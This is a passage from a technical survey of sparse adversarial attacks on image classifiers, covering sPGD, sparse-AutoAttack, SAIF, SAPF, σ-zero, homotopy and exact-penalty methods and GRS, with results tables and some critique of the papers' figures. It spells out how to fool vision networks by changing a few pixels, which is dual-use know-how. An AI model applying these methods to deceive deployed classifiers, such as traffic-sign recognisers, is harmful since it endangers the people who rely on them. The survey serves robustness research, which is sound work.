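| After 3 updates | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.88 | 2 and 3 |

Pixel 3's score gets closer to pixel 1's at every update, even though the attacked image doesn't yet include the change to pixel 3. On a real network, the scores can also get stuck on a poor set of pixels, because small changes in the scores usually don't alter which k pixels score highest. Redrawing the scores restarts only the choice of pixels, and the attack applies the changes it has already stored for the newly chosen ones.

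### Two gradients for the stored changes

Step 4 has two versions. The projected gradient, g ⊙ m, is zero outside the mask, so the attack updates the changes at only the k selected pixels. The unprojected gradient, g ⊙ σ(u), updates the changes at every pixel. Step 4 uses only the sign of the gradient and σ(u) is always positive, so the size of σ(u) makes no difference. The unprojected version therefore moves every colour value by 0.25 at each step, and four steps in the same direction take any value to its limit.

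The difference matters when an unselected pixel has a poor stored change. Suppose p = (0.2, 1, 0.1) and the mask is on pixels 1 and 2. Pixel 3 now has a mask gradient of 0.25, compared with 0.8 for pixel 1. The projected gradient leaves pixel 3's stored change at 0.1, so the pixel is unlikely to be selected until the attack redraws the scores. The unprojected gradient increases the change to 0.6 in two steps, which raises the mask gradient to 1.5.

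However, the gradient at an unselected pixel describes the effect of a small change from its original colour. The unprojected version can push that pixel's stored change to an extreme without ever applying it to the image, and on a non-linear network the full change may not help. The projected version updates only the changes in the current attack, so it refines them more reliably.

On CIFAR-10 with a 20-pixel limit, Zhong and colleagues found the projected version stronger on 9 of 15 networks and the unprojected version stronger on 5, with 1 tie. The unprojected version did better on three of the four networks trained against L2 attacks, though by at most 1.5 points. The projected version's largest lead was 11.7 points, on a network trained against PGD0.

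Because neither version is always better, Zhong and colleagues combine them in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). It runs the unprojected version first, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations and only on images where the earlier attacks failed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains that sPGD accepts every move, while Sparse-RS swaps randomly chosen pixels, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it improves the attack. sAA omits the original AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes, momentum and logit-based loss because they did not help under a pixel limit.

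### Results on CIFAR-10 and larger images

Zhong and colleagues tested the attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 20 pixels. They also used 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 200 pixels, and 500 traffic-sign photographs from GTSRB with a budget of 600 pixels.

To be fair to the older attacks, they ran PGD0 with one untargeted and nine targeted attempts, each with five restarts of 300 iterations, for 15,000 iterations in total. They also raised SAIF from its usual 100 iterations per attempt to 300 and tuned the settings of Sparse-RS. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the networks.

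| Images and training | No attack | PGD0 | SAIF | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, against L∞ | 87.4 | 25.2 | 40.4 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, against L2 | 90.6 | 22.5 | 49.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, against L1 | 80.7 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
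| CIFAR-10, against PGD0 | 77.5 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 83.0 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, against L1 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 18.6 | 19.0 | 50.2 | 16.6 |
| ImageNet-100, against PGD0 | 76.0 | 37.4 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 99.9 | 63.7 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 0.3 |

sPGD beat the older gradient attacks by a wide margin on most defended networks other than those trained on sPGD itself, which it seldom fools. The projected version cut the accuracy of the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network to 9.0%, while PGD0 cut it to 25.2% and SparseFool to 52.6%.

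On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS beat both versions of sPGD on all four L∞-trained networks, while the better version of sPGD won on all six networks trained against L1 or L2 attacks. On CIFAR-100, with 10 pixels, Sparse-RS again won on L∞-trained networks and sPGD on L1-trained ones. Random search, which Sparse-RS uses, does relatively well with small budgets. When Zhong and colleagues halved the CIFAR-10 budget to 10 pixels, the lead of Sparse-RS over the projected version of sPGD on the L∞-trained network in the table grew from 2.9 points to 6.5. Larger images have many more sets of pixels to try, and Sparse-RS left the L1-trained ImageNet-100 network with 50.2% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for sPGD.

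sPGD also needs fewer iterations. Below about 1,000, it was far ahead of Sparse-RS, whose results became very poor below 100. This makes sPGD practical for adversarial training, where Zhong and colleagues run it for only 20 iterations per image.

On a V100 graphics card, sPGD took 42 to 45 minutes to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59 for Sparse-RS, 122 for SAIF, 604 for CornerSearch and 750 for PGD0. The full sAA took 148 minutes. These times were measured on a network trained on sPGD, where most runs fail and therefore use every iteration, so attacking an ordinary network would take much less time.

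Removing parts of the attack showed where the improvement comes from. The test used the projected version on an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| With the split, but no hidden scores | 58.0% |
| With hidden scores | 33.9% |
| With hidden scores and redrawing | 18.1% |

The split alone made the attack weaker. Adding the hidden scores then lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, and randomly redrawing the mask lowered it by another 15.8, so a good part of sPGD's strength comes from the redrawing. The exact settings mattered little. Changing either step size by a factor of up to four changed accuracy by at most 2.9 points, and redrawing after 10 iterations without change instead of three changed it by 0.4.

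sPGD's images also transferred better than those from Sparse-RS. Of the projected version's attacks built on a VGG11 network, 43.9% also fooled a ResNet-18, compared with 28.4% for Sparse-RS. In this test, though, sPGD fooled the ResNet-18 it attacked directly on only about half the images, while in the main test 20 pixels were enough to fool an ordinary ResNet-18 every time. Zhong and colleagues report larger step sizes for the transfer test, but the step-size results suggest that this alone can't explain so large a drop.

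### Rows, patches and other patterns

Zhong and Liu extended sPGD to changes that form a pattern, such as a row of pixels or a square patch. Each possible position of the pattern gets a hidden score, and the attack builds the pixel mask by placing the pattern at the k highest-scoring positions. The gradient for a position is the sum of the mask gradients over the pixels that the pattern would cover.

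On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changing two 3-by-3 patches reduced accuracy to 1.9% with the projected version, 4.5% with an earlier gradient-based patch attack and 6.7% with Sparse-RS. The gap was larger for a single row, where sPGD reduced accuracy to 1.0% and Sparse-RS to 22.5%. Patterns need much smaller steps than separate pixels, so α is 0.0125 instead of 0.25. Some of the ImageNet-100 results for a single 14-by-14 patch, such as 7.5% and 1.7%, must be wrong, because accuracy on 500 images is always a multiple of 0.2%.

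### SAIF: a soft mask and Frank–Wolfe steps

SAIF lets each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1 and limits their sum to k. It also caps every stored change at ε, so that the perturbation is faint as well as sparse. The mask has an entry for each colour value, so k counts colour values. For an untargeted attack, SAIF solves

maximize loss(x + p ⊙ m) subject to Σ m_i ≤ k, 0 ≤ m_i ≤ 1 and |p_i| ≤ ε

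Both sets of constraints are convex, which suits the Frank–Wolfe method. At each iteration, SAIF finds the best allowed mask and changes for a linear model of the loss. The best mask z has a 1 at the k entries with the largest positive gradients and 0 elsewhere. The best changes v all have size ε, with signs that raise the loss. The attack then moves part of the way towards both:

m ← m + η(z − m) and p ← p + η(v − p)

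At iteration t, SAIF uses step size η = 1/(2^r·√(t + 1)) and raises r until the loss improves. Unlike SAIF, sPGD accepts steps that make the attack worse.

A soft mask lets SAIF move gradually between sets of pixels. In the three-pixel example, it can move from the mask (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1) through the halfway point (0.5, 1, 0.5), which PGD0's budget would forbid. The halfway mask sums to two but has three non-zero entries, so limiting the sum does not guarantee at most k changes. The mask has to become nearly binary before the perturbation is sparse enough.

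The stated constraints also omit the valid image range. If ε = 1 in the example, all three stored changes can reach 1 and the mask gradients are the weights 4, 3 and 2.5, so SAIF would choose pixels 1 and 2. Clipping the result to the valid range gives (0.2, 1, 0), and the attack fails. An implementation can avoid this by clipping p inside the search.

Imtiaz and colleagues tested SAIF on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with no effective cap on the changes. GreedyFool chooses pixels greedily, guided by a generator network.

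| Colour values allowed | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 2% | 4% | 15% | 32% | 32% |
| GreedyFool | 4% | 8% | 17% | 35% | 63% |
| SAIF | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

When each colour value could change by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, SAIF succeeded on 89% of images by changing up to 1,000 values, about 0.37% of the total, while GreedyFool succeeded on 41%. With random target classes and effectively no cap on the size of each change, SAIF succeeded on 84% of images using 200 values. The attack from *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) succeeded on 18% and took 1,500 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for SAIF.

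The CIFAR-10 results are harder to believe. Imtiaz and colleagues report that SAIF fooled a VGG-16 network on 91% of images by changing a single colour value, and on 90% by changing 30 values by at most 10/255 each. The second attack makes a total change of at most 1.18. In Croce and Hein's L1 tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the strongest attack was allowed a total change of 4 and still left 22% of images correctly classified. The networks differ, and VGG-16 already misclassified 7.7% of the unaltered images, but neither fact seems enough to explain the gap. Zhong and colleagues found SAIF much weaker, with an ordinary ResNet-18 keeping 31.8% accuracy when the attack changed 10 whole pixels.

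SAIF did better in Zhong and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests, where it cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.6%. It was less effective against adversarially trained networks, where they say it gets trapped in local optima.

### SAPF: pixel choice as an integer problem

Fan and colleagues keep the mask binary in their formulation. Their attack, SAPF, looks for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label:

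minimize ‖p ⊙ m‖₂² + λ·loss(x + p ⊙ m) subject to Σ m_i = k and every m_i equal to 0 or 1

This is a mixed-integer problem because p is continuous and m is not. SAPF replaces the binary condition with two continuous ones. All N mask entries must lie between 0 and 1, and the mask must lie on the sphere

Σ (m_i − ½)² = N/4

Inside the box, each term of this sum is at most ¼, so the sum equals N/4 only if every entry is 0 or 1. The two conditions together are therefore equivalent to the original one. The sphere is not convex, so the problem remains hard, but the attack can now use gradients.

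SAPF alternates between p and m. With the mask fixed, it updates p by ordinary gradient descent. With p fixed, it updates the mask using ADMM, a method that splits a problem with several constraints into simpler ones:

1. Make one copy of the mask and clip it to the box.
2. Make another copy and move it to the nearest point on the sphere.
3. Take gradient steps on the mask itself, with penalties for differing from either copy and for a sum other than k.
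4. Adjust the penalties according to the differences that remain, and repeat.

The penalty weights grow by 1% each time, which gradually forces the mask to become binary. Fan and colleagues allow 10 rounds with 2,000 gradient steps each for p and m, and try up to six values of λ. This takes up to 240,000 gradients per image, compared with 10,000 for a full run of sPGD. They say they can't prove convergence, because gradient descent solves each part only approximately, but report that the algorithm always converged in their experiments.

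In the SAPF paper's tests, the attack reached every target label on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 539 colour values, compared with 603 for the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, and its perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 0.44, compared with 0.81. On ImageNet, SAPF changed an average of 56,218 values and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 70,885.

These perturbations are hardly sparse, since SAPF changed about 18% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and 21% in an ImageNet image. Fan and colleagues chose these budgets to match their run of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which made far more changes than the average of 13 reported for CIFAR-10 in the original paper. The comparison therefore supports SAPF as a way to make moderately sparse changes smaller, but gives little evidence about attacks that change only a few pixels.

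Imtiaz and colleagues later reported that SAPF failed at every ImageNet budget they tried, up to 5,000 colour values, and took 1,142 seconds per image. Fan and colleagues had plotted ImageNet perturbations with as few as 100 values but gave no success rates, so the failure may depend partly on the settings.

### Penalizing the mask

Other attacks penalize the size of the mask instead of setting a fixed limit on its size. *AutoAdversary* adds the mask's average entry, multiplied by a weight λ, to the classification loss. A small network generates a nearly binary mask, so this average is close to the share of colour values that change. The attack uses a larger λ while the mask is too dense, then a smaller one once the mask is sparse, to give more weight to fooling the classifier.

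*Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) trains a generator to produce both the changes and the mask for any image. It penalizes the L1 norm of the mask, so the changes can still be large where needed. An L1 penalty on the perturbation would shrink the changes too, and rounding the small ones to zero afterwards could make the attack fail. In tests by Imtiaz and colleagues, the trained generator took 1.8 seconds per ImageNet image, but training it took more than seven days on one graphics card for each network attacked.

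## Replacing the pixel count with a smooth function or a penalty: σ-zero and related attacks

Mask-based attacks handle the pixel count through a second set of variables, while σ-zero (Cinà and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the perturbation directly. It replaces the count with a smooth function that has a useful gradient, and it sets small changes to zero as it runs. Two other methods keep the exact count as a penalty but optimize it differently.

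### The smooth count

The L0 count equals the sum of sign(δ_i)², because the sign of a number is −1, 0 or 1. Cinà and colleagues replace sign(δ_i) with δ_i/√(δ_i² + σ), where σ is a small positive constant. Squaring and adding gives

Σ δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ)

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. The sum is over colour values instead of pixels, so changing all three colours of a pixel adds at most 3. The table uses the paper's setting, σ = 0.001. The pull is the slope of each term, the rate at which shrinking the change would lower the smooth count.

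| Size of change | Contribution to smooth count | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

An L1 penalty pushes changes of every size toward zero with equal strength. The smooth count pushes hardest on changes of about 0.02 and barely at all on large ones, so an attack can make a few changes large without adding much to the count.

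This is enough to reverse the ranking in the three-pixel example. The L1 answer, (0.2, 1, 0.56), scores 2.97, and the two-pixel answer, (0, 1, 0.88), scores 2.00. The gradient also points the right way. From the L1 answer, the attack can lower pixel 1 slightly and raise pixel 3 by 1.6 times as much without affecting the margin. Per unit of change at pixel 1, this lowers pixel 1's contribution to the score by 0.24 and raises pixel 3's by 0.02. The same change would increase the L1 norm.

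The pull weakens again below 0.02 and disappears at zero. Very close to zero, the smooth count behaves like the squared L2 norm, which shrinks changes without removing them. σ-zero therefore needs a separate step to return values exactly to their originals.

### How σ-zero works

The attack minimizes

max(m(x + δ), 0) + [1 if the label is still correct] + (1/d)·Σ δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ)

Here m is the margin and d is the number of colour values, 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The last term is below 1, so any successful image scores below 1 and any failed one scores at least 1. The extra 1 doesn't affect the gradient.

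While the predicted label is correct, the attack reduces both the margin and the smooth count. Dividing the count by d limits its gradient to at most 0.007 per value on CIFAR-10, so the margin should normally dominate. Once the predicted label is wrong, the first two terms are zero and only the smooth count has a gradient. This switch replaces the search for the constant c in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

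The full procedure is short:

1. Start from the original image, with a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
3. Take a step of size η against the gradient and clip the image to the valid range.
4. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
5. Reduce η, following a cosine curve towards zero.
6. Raise τ by 0.01η if the label is wrong and lower it by the same amount if it is correct. Save the image if it is the success with the fewest changed values so far.
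7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, usually 1,000 times in total.

Step 4 leaves the remaining changes at full size, whereas soft thresholding shrinks them. Unlike the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), σ-zero doesn't limit how many values can enter the perturbation at once. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, the attack first changes 2,813 values of a frog photograph without changing the label. It later gets the label "chameleon" with 1,381 changes, and eventually with 52.

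σ-zero solves the three-pixel example in two iterations. The first gradient step proposes (1, 0.75, 0.625), and clipping cuts the change in pixel 1 to 0.2. This is below the threshold, so step 4 resets it and leaves (0, 0.75, 0.625), which lowers the margin by 3.8. The second iteration raises pixels 2 and 3 to their limits and resets pixel 1 again. The result, (0, 1, 1), succeeds with two pixels.

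The threshold excludes pixel 1 here because that pixel has little room to change, which is usually a sensible reason. But the threshold does not depend on the weights, so it could also remove a small change that has a large effect on the margin.

Normalizing the gradient matters most after a success, when the smooth count's gradient is very small. Step 2 scales it up so that the value with the largest gradient moves by the full η. For changes well above 0.03, the gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the change's size, so a change of 0.6 moves about an eighth as far as one of 0.3.

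Early in the run, this step is too large for careful pruning. In the example, pixels 2 and 3 have equal pulls, so the third iteration returns both to zero and the attack must start again. Once η has fallen to 0.1, the same step would lower them only to 0.9. The large early steps may help the attack try different sets of values, and they can't lose a good result because the attack has already saved it.

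### Tests against other attacks

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks, using the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. They tested 22 networks in all, most of them adversarially trained. They ran every attack with the default settings of its published code and let it change each colour value separately.

Two of the minimum-norm attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. VFGA adds random noise to selected colour values, and PDPGD minimizes continuous substitutes for the number of changed values, such as the L1/2 norm. The table gives the median number of changed colour values after 1,000 iterations.

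| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, L1-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 126 | 90 | 800 | 460 | 572 |
| PDPGD | 27 | 63 | 75 | not run | not run |
| VFGA | 11 | 24 | 51 | 14 | 66 |
| FMN | 7 | 26 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 7 | 16 | 34 | 7 | 31 |
| σ-zero | 5 | 11 | 32 | 5 | 23 |

σ-zero fooled every network on every image in these runs. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, it needed at most 24 changes on 76.5% of images, compared with 66.0% for Brendel–Bethge and 48.9% for FMN. Its lead over Brendel–Bethge was much smaller on the L1-trained network, at 38.6% to 36.5%.

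These percentages include images that the network already gets wrong, which count as successes with no changes and also lower the medians. On two of the ImageNet networks, every attack has a median of zero, so the networks must have misclassified at least half of the images before any attack. But their listed accuracies are 56% and 64%, which suggests that something in the set-up was different. Comparing attacks on the same network is still fair, but comparing medians between networks is less reliable.

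The attacks differ more in time than in sparsity. σ-zero, FMN and Brendel–Bethge all made about 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, they took 0.73, 0.59 and 4.68 seconds, respectively. On the L∞-trained ImageNet network in the table, they took 5.7, 4.3 and 178 seconds.

Cinà and colleagues describe σ-zero as 10 times faster than Brendel–Bethge on one CIFAR-10 network and 100 times faster on one ImageNet network, but their timings give ratios of about 7 and 74. Across all the networks they timed, the ratio ranges from 2 to 12 on CIFAR-10 and from 31 to 196 on ImageNet. Brendel–Bethge's extra time must come from the calculations between passes, which Brendel and colleagues had found added little time in their tests. VFGA made fewer passes than σ-zero on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it made between about half and twice as many, and it needed more than 40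 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 3 at most for σ-zero.

Shorter runs reduce σ-zero's advantage in sparsity. Cinà and colleagues found that with 100 iterations, σ-zero still succeeded on every image, while FMN failed on more than half of the images for the L1-trained network in the table. But Brendel–Bethge had a lower median than σ-zero on five of ten CIFAR-10 networks. On the L1-trained network, Brendel–Bethge had a median of 37, compared with 43 for σ-zero, but took about ten times as long.

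### Using σ-zero with a fixed budget

σ-zero looks for the smallest perturbation, but a tester can also stop it as soon as it succeeds within a budget. Cinà and colleagues compared this version with PGD0, sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. They gave Sparse-RS twice as many iterations because it needs no backward passes. The budget was 24 colour values on the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network. σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images, Sparse-RS on 72.5%, both versions of sparse-PGD on about 66% and PGD0 on 38.2%.

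On CIFAR-10, longer runs narrowed the gap between σ-zero and the other attacks. With 5,000 iterations and the same budget, σ-zero was the best attack on only four of eight networks, though no other attack beat it by more than about 2 points. On ImageNet, with a budget of 100 values, it was still ahead on all six networks, by up to 11 points.

Results can differ when the budget counts whole pixels, because σ-zero isn't designed to minimize the number of pixels changed. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reported that, at fixed pixel budgets, σ-zero and PGD0 failed to fool the classifier on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images as sparse-AutoAttack did.

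### Which parts of σ-zero matter

Cinà and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed, using two CIFAR-10 networks. The paper's labels for these networks don't match its main results, but the figures for the full attack match those reported there for the two L1-trained networks. The table gives the median number of changed values.

| Version | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
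| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient normalization | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no normalization | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |
| No threshold, no normalization | 3,004 | 3,064 |

The threshold produces nearly all the sparsity. Without it, the attack changes almost every colour value, as expected from the weak pull on small changes toward zero. Adapting the threshold hardly matters when the attack normalizes the gradient, but helps a lot when it doesn't.

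Every version in the table includes the smooth count, so the experiment does not measure how much the smooth count contributes. A useful test would keep the adaptive threshold and drop the smooth count. After each success, such an attack would raise the threshold until enough changes disappeared to restore the correct label. The smooth count, σ-zero's main idea, may therefore matter less than the attack's results suggest.

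The exact value of σ matters little. On 1,000 images for one L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, the median number of changes stayed between 12 and 14 as σ varied from 0.1 to 0.0000001. This is probably due to normalization. After a success, the step depends only on the relative sizes of the pulls, which barely depend on σ when the changes are well above √σ. At σ = 0.1, √σ is 0.32 and most changes are no longer well above it, and the share of images fooled with 50 changes or fewer fell from at least 92% to between 80% and 85%. Starting the threshold anywhere from 0 to 0.5 also made little difference.

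σ-zero's perturbations are easy to see. Cinà and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because their aim is to find out how few values an attacker has to change. They also found that different attacks often change different parts of an image, and suggest using several together.

### Keeping the exact count: the homotopy attack

An attack can also put the exact count in its objective, as *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* did in 2021. The homotopy attack solves

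minimize loss(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀ subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The loss measures how far the image is from being misclassified, and λ is the penalty for each changed colour value. The limit ε, set to 0.05, keeps the changes faint.

After each gradient step on the loss, the attack clips the proposed changes and scores them with the same formula as PGD0's projection. PGD0 keeps the k highest-scoring changes, whereas the homotopy attack keeps every change that scores above 2sλ, where s is the step size, and resets the other values to their originals. Above this threshold, the benefit of keeping a change exceeds its penalty λ.

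The right λ is unknown, so the attack starts with a large value and lowers it in stages, beginning each stage from the previous solution. The three-pixel example illustrates this with the margin as the loss, no limit ε and steps of 0.3. The first proposal has the same scores as under PGD0: 0.44, 0.81 and 0.56. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.6, so the attack changes only pixel 2, which isn't enough. Lowering λ to 0.9 reduces the threshold to 0.54 and adds pixel 3. Two steps later the attack reaches (0, 1, 1) and succeeds. Starting at λ = 0.7 would have changed all three pixels at once.

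On a real network, a small reduction in λ can suddenly add many values, because a weighted sum can skip the solutions in between. The homotopy attack therefore limits how many values each stage can add, keeping only the largest changes. If the average change is well below ε, the attack is probably stuck in a poor local minimum, so it adds fewer new values and takes extra gradient steps on the ones it has already changed. It stops at the first success and does no pruning afterwards.

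The table gives the mean number of changed colour values in the paper's tests, where every attack succeeded on every image. StrAttack is an earlier method that favours changes in groups of neighbouring pixels. The times are for targeted attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | Seconds, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
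| GreedyFool | 289 | 116 | 10,837 | 1,128 | 0.4 / 71 |
| SAPF | 518 | 352 | 54,743 | 2,063 | 100 / 1,590 |
| StrAttack | 546 | not run | 55,410 | not run | 143 / 2,243 |
| Homotopy | 165 | 72 | 2,706 | 387 | 23 / 517 |

GreedyFool had the same limit of 0.05 on each change. SAPF and StrAttack have no such limit, so the experimenters tuned them until their largest changes averaged about 0.05.

These counts are much higher than σ-zero's because of the limit on each change. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, the homotopy attack changed the 72 selected values by an average of 0.048 each, almost the maximum allowed, whereas σ-zero can change a value from 0 to 1.

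Two additional controls, the limit on new values and the extra steps, account for much of the result on ImageNet. In a separate targeted test, the full attack changed an average of 2,889 values. Without the two controls, it changed 16,343, more than the 13,582 changed by a version that searched for a single λ instead of lowering it in stages. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 168 for the full attack, 223 without the controls and 283 for the single-λ version, so lowering λ in stages did help there. The test removed both controls together, so it does not show which one mattered more.

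### An exact penalty with helper variables

Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, reach the exact count by another route. Their method gives each pixel a helper variable y_i that can't be negative, and requires δ_i·y_i = 0. It then adds a cost for each helper variable, such as

y_i(y_i − 2)

The helper variable for an unchanged pixel can take its best value, 1, which adds −1 to the total. If the pixel changes, the variable must be 0 and adds nothing, so each changed pixel raises the total by exactly 1. Kanzow and Weiß prove that the new problem has the same local and global minima as the original.

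The condition δ_i·y_i = 0 is still awkward, so they replace it with a penalty, α|δ_i|·y_i. Under suitable conditions, a large enough finite α preserves the minima, so they call the penalty exact.

Solving for the best y_i shows how this penalty treats each pixel. Apart from a constant, the cost of a change δ_i is

1 − max(0, 1 − α|δ_i|/2)²

With α = 10, the penalty is 0.10 for a change of 0.01 and 1 for any change of 0.2 or more, much like σ-zero's smooth count. The main difference is that this penalty has a kink at zero, like the L1 norm. The size of its slope near zero is about α, while the smooth count's slope there is close to zero, so an optimizer can return a pixel exactly to its original value without a separate threshold.

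Raising α gradually moves the penalty from something like the L1 norm towards the exact count. In the three-pixel example with α = 1, the L1 answer has a slightly lower penalty than the two-pixel answer, 1.42 compared with 1.44. With α = 2, the two-pixel answer has the lower penalty, 1.99 compared with 2.17. If α is too large too soon, the penalty doesn't push changes above 2/α towards zero, so Kanzow and Weiß start α at 1 and raise it during the run.

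They tested the method on the first 100 MNIST training images, using one network they had trained themselves. They compared two ways of solving the penalized problem against a third method, plain L0 proximal steps, which apply the same keep-or-restore rule as the homotopy attack but without its extra controls. All three gradually increased the weight on fooling the network until the label changed.

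| Method | Average number of changed pixels |
|---|---|
| Exact penalty, projected gradient steps | 11 |
| Plain L0 proximal steps | 17 |
| Exact penalty, proximal steps | 29 |

One version of the exact penalty beat the plain method and the other did much worse, so the choice of solver mattered more than the penalty. The plain method was much faster.

The loss may have held all three methods back. It rewards raising the log-probabilities of all nine wrong labels, although an untargeted attack needs only one of them to score higher than the true label. Carlini and Wagner had criticized the saliency-map attack for a similar reason. Kanzow and Weiß call their loss a heuristic and say that its two parts may need different weights.

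The test used only 100 images and one network, and included no established attack for comparison, so it cannot show how the exact penalty ranks against σ-zero. σ-zero's medians on MNIST were 16 and 9, but both networks were adversarially trained.

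## When the gradient can be trusted for a full pixel change

σ-zero, sparse-PGD and most of the other attacks choose large pixel changes using a gradient that describes only small ones. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how wrong the gradient's predictions are and used the results to design an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS).

The paper divides each step of a pixel-limited attack into two parts, proposing a new set of k pixels with their colours and then deciding whether to keep it. sPGD uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only improvements.

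### How wrong the prediction can be

Suppose an attack changes pixel i, which was still at its original colour, and leaves every other pixel alone. Let g_i be the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel's C colour channels, and let v be the change in those channels. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g_i·v. The true change, Δm, satisfies

|Δm − g_i·v| ≤ λ_i·C/2

The curvature constant λ_i limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. We can prove the bound by following the pixel from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction t of the distance, the gradient has changed by at most λ_i·t·‖v‖₂. Adding up the resulting errors over the whole path gives at most λ_i·‖v‖₂²/2. No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖₂² is at most C, the number of channels. A colour pixel has three channels, so the error is at most 1.5λ_i.

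The error bound shrinks with the square of the change. If each channel changes by 8/255, a common limit in L∞ attacks, the pixel's predicted effect is about 32 times smaller than for a full change, but the error bound is about 1,000 times smaller. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) studied this error for attacks that change the whole image slightly. Networks trained against stronger attacks had smaller errors in that study, but this does not show that they stay nearly linear over a full pixel change.

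To compare pixels, GRS computes the largest drop in the margin that the gradient predicts for each one. This is the add score:

Φ_i = Σ_c max( −g_ic·(1 − x_ic), g_ic·x_ic )

The first term is the predicted drop from raising channel c to 1, and the second is the predicted drop from lowering it to 0. In the three-pixel example, the add scores are 0.8, 3 and 2.5. These are the same products of weight and room that the L0 version of the Brendel–Bethge attack uses.

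If Φ_i is greater than λ_i·C/2, adding the pixel is certain to lower the margin. The gradient ranks two pixels correctly whenever their scores differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. The margin in the example is linear, so λ is zero and every prediction is exact. If λ were 1 for each of these greyscale pixels, each error bound would be 0.5. Adding any of the three would still be certain to help. But the scores of pixels 2 and 3 differ by only 0.5, which is less than their combined bound of 1, so pixel 3 might be the better choice.

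The bound can't show whether a change with a score below the threshold will succeed. It also covers only one added pixel at a time, so it doesn't identify the best set of pixels. An attacker can't easily use it to check a real network, because λ is unknown and may be infinite, since a ReLU network's gradient has jumps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore measures the errors directly instead of estimating λ.

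### Adding pixels is harder to predict than removing them

The measurements cover 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks, sAT and sTRADES, had been trained on attacks generated by sPGD. The experimenters ran a simple version of GRS on each network and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. On images that were still classified correctly, they changed each unchanged pixel and restored each changed one, one at a time, and compared the true changes in the margin with the predicted ones.

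For removals, the prediction is the drop score, −g_j·v_j, which estimates how much a pixel's current change contributes to the attack. The table gives correlations before step 1,000. A rank correlation of 1 means the gradient ranks the pixels correctly, 0 means its ranking is useless, and a negative value means its ranking tends to be backwards.

| Networks | Adding, rank correlation | Adding, linear correlation | Removing, rank correlation |
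|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, five trained against L∞ | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, four trained against L2 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.15 |
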